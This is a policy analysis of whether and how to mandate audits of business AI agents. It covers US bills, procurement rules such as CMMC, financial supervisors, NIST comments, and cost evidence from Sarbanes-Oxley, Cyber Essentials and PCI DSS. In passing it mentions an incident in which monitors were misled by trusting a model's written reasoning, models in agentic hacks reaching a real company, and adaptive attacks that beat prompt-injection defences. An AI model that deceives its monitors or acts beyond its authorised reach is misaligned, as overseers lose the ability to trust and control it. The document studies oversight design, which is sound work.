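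Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then expire and must be reintroduced. In preparation, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was working on a safety bill with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, according to a September report cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

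Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible. Any bill would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, and the administration's adviser has just dismissed outside testing as capture. A narrow bill about NIST standards and contractors looks easier to pass than one that licenses verifiers and gives them access to everything.

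### Selling to the government

A purchaser can make an audit a condition of purchase without a new law, as the US government already does for cybersecurity.

Suppose a company wants to sell a cloud-hosted version of the refund agent to the US Mint, which sells coins to collectors. Under FedRAMP's traditional route, the programme selects a baseline of controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue, with just over 300 for a moderate-risk service. An independent assessor tests these controls, and agencies rely on the result. The moderate baseline includes SC-7(5), which requires denying network traffic by default. Although the catalogue itself is voluntary, the company must therefore prove to the assessor that its service meets this requirement before it can make the sale.

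The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) works in much the same way. Suppliers that handle sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 requirements, which NIST derived mainly from SP 800-53. One requirement is to deny network traffic by default. If a maker of aircraft parts used an agent to read the Pentagon's technical drawings, the machine running the agent would be in scope.

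CMMC also has unusually clear rules for failures. A supplier starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it misses. With at least 88 points, it can get a conditional certificate and fix minor gaps within 180 days. The network rule is worth five points, and a supplier can't postpone a five-point item. A supplier with an open firewall would therefore get no certificate, even if it met the other 109 requirements.

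Under the schedule set in 2025, the Pentagon was to start requiring outside certification in many contracts on 10 November 2026, after a year in which most suppliers could assess themselves. The certificate lasts three years, but if an agent's exact configuration changes once a week, it would cover less than 1% of that period by the drift formula given earlier. A senior official must also affirm compliance every year. A knowingly false statement can lead to triple damages under the False Claims Act, which should give the official a reason to check whether controls such as the firewall have changed.

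Neither programme covers an agent's purpose, so an assessment under either would not detect a missing cap on refunds. The defence authorisation act for 2026 may narrow this gap. It directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to build on existing programmes such as CMMC.

The government's purchasing rules for AI are less specific. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office directs agencies to write contracts that let them monitor an AI system's performance and risks, and that stop vendors from training public models on agency data without consent. It also encourages terms requiring vendors to give notice before adding new AI features. With such a term, the Mint could learn of a change to the refund tool that it would otherwise never hear about. A December 2025 memo requires vendors of language models to supply documents such as a model card and an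 acceptable use policy, mainly so that agencies can check for political bias. An agency could request an attested configuration under its general contracting powers, but neither memo requires it to.

### Financial supervisors and Singapore's framework

Bank supervisors can demand evidence from a firm without a statute about AI. In 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), whose members include central banks and finance ministries, consulted on sound practices for adopting AI. The practices don't bind anyone directly, but national supervisors often base their expectations of banks on such documents.

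According to AIUC's response, the draft already refers to least privilege, transaction controls, boundaries for human approval, kill switches and monitoring of individual actions. A bank that followed it would have controls similar to the retailer's five. The draft also discusses audit rights, independent audits that several firms share, and external attestations.

AIUC asked the FSB to go further for material or high-risk uses, with each assessment ending in a written conclusion about a specific deployment. The conclusion would state the system's boundary, the approved limits, the remaining risks and the changes that would require reassessment. AIUC argues that assessing the underlying model alone can't establish whether a configured deployment is properly controlled.

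Its most useful suggestion is a list of exposure indicators, including the maximum value and speed of the transactions an agent can make. A bank that had to report the maximum value for a refund agent would have to notice if nothing capped the total. A supervisor could then compare banks or see, for example, that 40 of them depended on the same agent platform.

AIUC sells such assurance, but its recommendations are fairly restrained. It recommends outside assessors only where warranted, such as when a bank lacks expertise or an agent has substantial authority, and it doesn't ask the FSB to require any particular certificate.

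Singapore has the most direct government guidance on how to set up an agent. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which is meant for ordinary businesses as well as AI developers. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data, give the agent an identity traceable to a responsible person, and require human approval at significant steps such as irreversible actions. It also recommends testing before launch, a gradual release and continuous monitoring. These recommendations cover much of the refund agent's specification, including the $200 limit.

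Singapore's framework is voluntary and doesn't require outside attestation. The country could give it more force through its financial supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which proposed separate guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that also cover agents. The authority's guidelines aren't law, but it has a good deal of influence over banks because it can question their management.

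### What companies and advocacy groups asked NIST for

NIST received more than 80 substantive comments in March 2026 after it asked how to secure agents. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) found wide agreement among the commenters on the engineering. Most wanted NIST to extend existing documents such as SP 800-53, as it is now doing with its planned overlays for AI, rather than invent a new system. Several argued for at least one safeguard that follows fixed rules and operates outside the model. Two groups cited research in which attackers who adapted their methods beat defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks more than 90% of the time.

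Respondents to NIST's request for information disagreed about how much should be mandatory. Trade associations, including TechNet and the Consumer Technology Association, asked for voluntary guidance that doesn't prescribe particular methods. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large risks from AI, wanted stricter measures. In its filing, *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) argues that self-assessment isn't enough and that people with no commercial interest in a system should identify its risks. He also proposes a mandatory bill of materials listing an agent's model, software, tools and outside components, with their versions and known vulnerabilities.

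That list would make attestation considerably easier, because an auditor could compare it with the running system. Requiring every small business to produce one would be harder to justify. ACT, an association of app developers, warned that guidance built around the largest cloud companies could shut out small developers. Mallah proposes scaling the assessment to an agent's autonomy, authority, possible harm and surroundings, so that a read-only research assistant would face far less scrutiny than an agent that can make payments. The refund agent would fall somewhere between the two, but the filings don't specify exactly where.

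Other disputes were about what the evidence should contain:

- Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, wanted agents in virtual machines. The common alternative, containers, share the core of the host's operating system, so one flaw there can expose everything on the machine. A standard that asks only for "isolation" would accept both.
- Mallah wants logs of how an agent plans as well as what it does. AIUC told the FSB the opposite, that auditors should rely on records of actions and treat a model's account of its reasoning as unverified. AIUC has the better argument for audits, given that monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident by believing what the model had written. Investigators would still want the plans.
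- Researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that work 99.9% to 99.999% of the time. By the 3/n rule, supporting the lower figure takes about 3,000 clean tests and the higher one 300,000.
- Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that federal definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The refund agent that pays anyone who sends an angry email is such a case.

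The arguments about how to identify agents were the most commercial. Okta, GoDaddy and others each promoted an approach, and GoDaddy's would build on internet domain names, which it sells. GoDaddy now also supports the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which NIST would write the standards. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that any single company can control the whole framework, because the filers work at many different layers. They worry more that every competitor will have to build around whichever design NIST picks.

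### Courts and insurers

Wallsten and Oh Lam also argue that voluntary standards rarely stay voluntary in practice. Once NIST publishes one, federal buyers may copy it into contracts, insurers may ask about it before they sell a policy, and courts may use it to decide what a careful company would have done. Even if the trade associations get the voluntary guidance they want, it could therefore become close to a requirement.

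The law on agents that attack outsiders is less settled. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether to hold AI companies liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, FTC rules or new legislation. The Act fits awkwardly because it mainly punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and Anthropic's staff hadn't intended their models to reach a real company. Negligence may fit better, since a claimant would only have to show that a careful company would have tested the connection.

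The FTC can force a company to accept outside checks after a failure. Its settlements over poor data security have often required an independent assessment every two years for 20 years. If the refund agent leaked customers' addresses through the open firewall, a settlement could require the retailer to undergo these assessments, but only after the harm had occurred.

Under SB 813, an audit against California's new standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from AI. This may encourage companies with good controls to get audited. As long as audits remain voluntary, it could also discourage companies that suspect their controls are bad, because plaintiffs could use a report that a firewall was open for 90 days as evidence against them.

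## Costs and measured effects of mandatory audits

If a law required a retailer to have its refund agent audited, the retailer would have to pay for the audit whether or not it prevented any harm. There are no results yet from mandatory audits of business agents, so the best evidence comes from older rules on computer security and company accounts. That evidence can overstate the benefits of audits, because careful companies are more likely to get certified and would probably have had fewer accidents anyway.

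### Cyber Essentials and its insurance claims

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that covers five groups of basic security controls, such as firewalls and secure settings. At the basic level, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body verifies the answers. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing. The scheme is voluntary, but some government contracts require it.

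The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by Britain's technology ministry (DSIT), cites a 2022 finding that certified organisations made 80% fewer insurance claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. By October 2024 the figure had risen to 92%, and a minister presented it in the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* as proof that the scheme works.

A lower claim rate among certified organisations doesn't prove that certification reduces claims, because careful organisations may be more likely to get certified. Suppose that each year 1 in 100 careful organisations makes a claim and 5 in 100 careless ones do. If all the careful organisations and none of the careless ones got certified, the certified group would make 80% fewer claims even if the certificate had no effect. Real organisations don't divide this cleanly, but the evaluation found signs of this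 pattern. Scheme users thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway. They also rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 among organisations that had never been certified.

The evidence for the controls themselves is better. An earlier study cited in the evaluation found that they dealt with 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities it examined, and that none were dealt with without them. Certification should therefore help if it leads a careless organisation to switch the controls on. To measure how often that happens, researchers could compare claims from the 35% of users who first got certified mainly because government contracts required it with claims from similar firms without such contracts.

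The minister also said that organisations have fewer supplier incidents when they require suppliers to be certified. The evaluation's survey offers little support for this. Only 8% of users had noticed such a reduction, 35% had not, and the rest found it too difficult to say.

### Auditing the controls behind company accounts

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404(a) requires the managers of every public company to assess its internal controls over financial reporting. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to attest to that assessment, which is close to what a mandate for agents would look like.

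Companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares are exempt from 404(b), and for several years they could delay complying with all of Section 404. Companies just below that threshold are probably about as careful as those just above it. In *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, Iliev (2010) used the threshold and a similar delay for foreign firms to separate the law's effect from existing differences between companies that complied and those that didn't. Iliev found that the law made companies report their earnings more conservatively, as Congress had intended, but also imposed real costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of small firms. The study covers the early years, before a revised standard in 2007 reduced the auditors' work.

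Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, reached a more favourable result. According to a summary by Freewritings.law (2018), about 9.3% of exempt firms that called their controls effective had ineffective ones, and having an outside auditor lowered that share to 5.8%.

Ge and colleagues estimated that the exemption saved small firms $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but cost them $719 million in lower operating performance because they left problems unfixed. They also estimated that the firms' failure to disclose bad controls delayed a $935 million fall in market value. That fall shouldn't simply be added to the $719 million, since investors who sold before it gained what the buyers lost.

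Audit fees also don't include staff time. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, suggests that fees make up almost half of what companies subject to 404(b) spend on Section 404. If the exemption saved twice the fees, or $776 million, the exemption would roughly break even. That savings estimate is probably too high, because exempt firms still have to do their own assessment. The audits seem to have been worth their cost, but not by a wide margin.

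A simple comparison of exempt and audited companies would not have shown any of this. Each year from 2014 to 2016, about 2.5% of small exempt companies (excluding the newest) had to make a major correction to their accounts, compared with 2.7% of the medium-sized companies that needed an audit. These similar rates don't show that the audits were useless, because the companies differed in size and an auditor who finds more errors also causes more corrections.

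### Payment cards

The payment card standard, PCI DSS, is a private mandate that card companies wrote and banks impose on the shops whose card payments they process. Only shops with more than about a million card transactions a year may need an on-site audit. The rest fill in a questionnaire and pay an approved company to scan their website for flaws.

*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) tested whether those scans work. The researchers built an imitation online shop, planted security flaws in it and bought scans from six companies, at prices from $250 to $2,995 a year. All six certified the shop while it still had major flaws. The researchers then checked 1,203 real shops with their own tool and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have made them non-compliant. Because the researchers planted the flaws themselves, differences in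 how careful firms are couldn't have skewed the first result. But the experiment didn't measure whether the standard prevents thefts.

Many companies also let their controls lapse between checks. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* found that fewer than half of organisations had kept their controls in place when assessed several months before their annual assessment. Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, cite Verizon figures showing that full compliance fell from 43.4% in 2020 to 14.3% in 2023, though the last drop came while companies were preparing for a new version of the standard.

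Figures on actual breaches are harder to interpret. eWeek's *PCI DSS-Compliant Companies Suffer Fewer Data Breaches* describes a vendor-sponsored survey in which 63% of compliant organisations had suffered no more than one breach, compared with 22% of non-compliant ones. As with Cyber Essentials, the gap could arise because careful firms are both more likely to comply and less likely to be breached. NAFCU, a credit union association, cited a Verizon finding that every breached company it had studied in ten years was non-compliant at the time. But four in five retailers were failing the standard, and an investigator who searches a company after a breach will nearly always find some violation. The retailer Target had been marked compliant before it leaked the details of 40 million cards in 2013.

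Park and Hastings argue that weak enforcement explains why only 32% comply with PCI DSS, compared with 92% for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. But they calculated the 92% from the number of penalties, which doesn't measure compliance, since a regulator that never fined anybody would score 100%. They are more persuasive when they argue that banks may enforce PCI DSS weakly because they have to police their own customers and may not want to lose them. Auditors in Gujarat had a similar conflict of interest because the factories they audited chose and paid them.

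### What an attestation might cost

Under CMMC, the Pentagon's certification scheme for suppliers, a small supplier would spend an estimated $37,196 over three years to assess itself against the 110 requirements, or $104,670 with an outside assessor (Federal Register, 2024). The assessor would receive only $31,234 of the larger sum, for 120 hours of work. Most of the rest would pay for staff and consultants to prepare the evidence and take part in the assessment. These estimates can't show whether certification prevents harm, because most suppliers could still assess themselves until November 2026.

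These are official estimates, not market prices, and they exclude the cost of the controls. The estimate for CMMC's highest level does include new controls. A small supplier would spend $2.7 million on engineering at first and $490,000 a year afterwards, while the extra assessment would cost only $12,802 over three years, partly because government staff carry it out.

Auditors usually quote prices privately for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, so the cost estimates below rely on CMMC and Sarbanes-Oxley instead. The estimates cover a small vendor that sells one agent and has annual sales of $2 million, and a large vendor that runs dozens of agents and has annual sales of $2 billion.

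| | Yearly cost | Share of sales | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vendor, low | $35,000 | 1.8% | A CMMC outside assessment every three years |
| Small vendor, high | $100,000 | 5% | The same assessment every year |
| Large vendor, low | $440,000 | 0.02% | The median rise in audit fees when 404(b) first applies ($219,000), doubled for staff time |
| Large vendor, high | $1.5 million | 0.08% | That rise plus the average internal cost of Sarbanes-Oxley for a company this size |

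Any of these estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. An audit of five controls should take less work than one of 110 requirements, but agents change often and few auditors have experience with them. The figures exclude repairs and the checks between audits that would catch drift. The gap between the two vendors is more reliable than the amounts, because under either estimate the small vendor would spend a share of its sales dozens of times larger than the large vendor would.

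### The case against a mandate

The payment card evidence supports the objection that companies would comply only on paper, at least for questionnaires and cheap scans. This is less of a problem when the auditor personally tries the connection or requests the $201 refund. A regulator could also copy Rahaman and colleagues' method by setting up a dummy company with an open firewall and seeing which auditors notice.

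Critics also worry that audits create false confidence. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct their accounts. Auditors had warned about the controls of only 34% of them and had given the rest a favourable opinion. If 10% of vendors have bad controls, and an audit catches 34% of those and never fails a good vendor, a clean report lowers the chance that a vendor's controls are bad only from 10% to about 7%. A buyer who treats the report as a guarantee could end up worse off than one who had no report and stayed cautious.

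The evidence is strongest for the third objection, that a fixed cost favours large firms. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reported GAO figures showing that the smallest public companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for the largest. Small firms can also pay more in total. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon expected CMMC's simplest self-assessment to cost a small supplier nearly $6,000 and a larger one about $4,000.

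It is less clear whether these costs drive firms out of business. A study summarised on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (*Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?*, 2018) found no harm to small firms' investment. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) estimates that various disclosure and governance rules cost a typical US public company 4.1% of its market value, but finds that these costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of public companies. This is only partly reassuring, because an AI start-up with few customers may be more fragile than a company that has already sold shares to the public.

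Standards also become outdated, and the law can slow their replacement. US rules on publishing regulations require an agency to name a specific revision of any standard it adopts, so the Pentagon tied CMMC to the second revision of NIST's requirements even though NIST had already published the third. For agents, the harm from fixing a control in regulation depends on how quickly that control becomes outdated. Blocking unneeded outgoing connections has been good advice for decades, and regulators could safely require it. A list of prompt injections could be out of date within months, so regulators should leave it to testers.

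### Liability, incident reporting and voluntary certificates

Liability costs a careful company little in advance, and it also applies to careless ones. But it only works if somebody notices the harm and traces it to the company responsible. The retailer's firewall kept no record of outgoing connections for three months, so a customer whose address leaked might never prove where it came from. The company also has to be able to pay. A vendor with sales of $2 million would go bankrupt long before it covered a $200 million loss, so the threat of a bigger judgment wouldn't change its behaviour much. Liability therefore works best on large companies, which can also most easily afford an audit.

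Incident reporting is also cheap, and the summer of 2026 provided a good, though unplanned, test of it. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic found three incidents within days. An annual audit might have taken much longer to find them. But incidents are reported only after somebody has been harmed, and a company that keeps poor logs will have fewer to report than one that keeps good logs. An audit can help with the logging problem by checking the logs.

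Voluntary certification has the worst selection problem, because the organisations that most need checking can opt out. The Record reports that almost ten years after Cyber Essentials began, just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible British organisations held a certificate. Buyers can raise that number considerably by demanding certification. Scheme users said that a third of the contracts they had signed in the previous year required it.

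No study of these alternatives separates causal effects from selection effects as well as Iliev's study of Sarbanes-Oxley does, so the case for preferring any of them to an audit rests mostly on reasoning.

### Matching the check to what the agent can do

An audit is worth paying for if

p × r × L > C,

where p is the yearly chance of a serious incident without the audit, r the share of incidents that the audit prevents, L the loss from one incident and C the yearly cost. Suppose p is 2%. For r, the drop in misreporting under Sarbanes-Oxley gives about 38%, though that is only a stand-in because false reports aren't incidents. A $35,000 audit then pays for itself only if an incident would cost more than about $4.6 million. That rules out most agents that answer questions about opening hours, and it easily includes an agent that could do $100 million of damage.

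A tiered rule would require deeper checks of agents that can do more harm. Among existing mandates, Sarbanes-Oxley sets its tiers by company size, PCI DSS by the number of card transactions, and the Pentagon by the sensitivity of the information. The Pentagon refused to exempt small suppliers because a leaked document does the same damage whatever the size of the supplier. That reasoning suits agents best, since a five-person company can run an agent that moves millions of dollars.

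| What the agent can do | Check | Rough yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read public information and answer questions | A short self-assessment | $6,000 or less |
| Take actions with a low, enforced limit on total losses | A fuller self-assessment, plus outside tests of the main limits | About $15,000 |
| Move large sums, read sensitive records, or run its own code with internet access | An outside audit and frequent automated checks | $35,000 to $100,000 for a small vendor |
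| Break into other systems or control critical infrastructure | Deep access for the auditor, attacks on the sandbox and live monitoring | $300,000 or more |

The refund agent would probably start in the third tier. Without a cap on total refunds, someone who took over its machine could steal $18,000 every 15 minutes, or about $3.5 million over a weekend. With a cap of $5,000 an hour, they could steal at most $240,000 in the same time. An engineer could add the cap in an afternoon, and the retailer could then move the agent down a tier and save perhaps $20,000 a year.

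Audit tiers based on an agent's powers have an advantage over tiers based on company size because companies can avoid an audit by limiting those powers, which is the purpose of the rule. Size-based tiers encourage companies to stay small to avoid an audit, which is wasteful. Ewens and colleagues estimated the cost of regulation from the way companies bunch just below the thresholds where stricter rules begin.

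Companies could still avoid a higher tier by splitting one powerful agent into ten weaker ones, so the tier should depend on the combined powers of all the agents a company runs for the same job. Companies could also put an agent in too low a tier or fill in the self-assessment carelessly, as many online shops seem to do. A regulator could audit one in 20 lower-tier companies at random each year. If each audit cost $35,000 and all the lower-tier companies shared the bill, each would pay an extra $1,750 a year.
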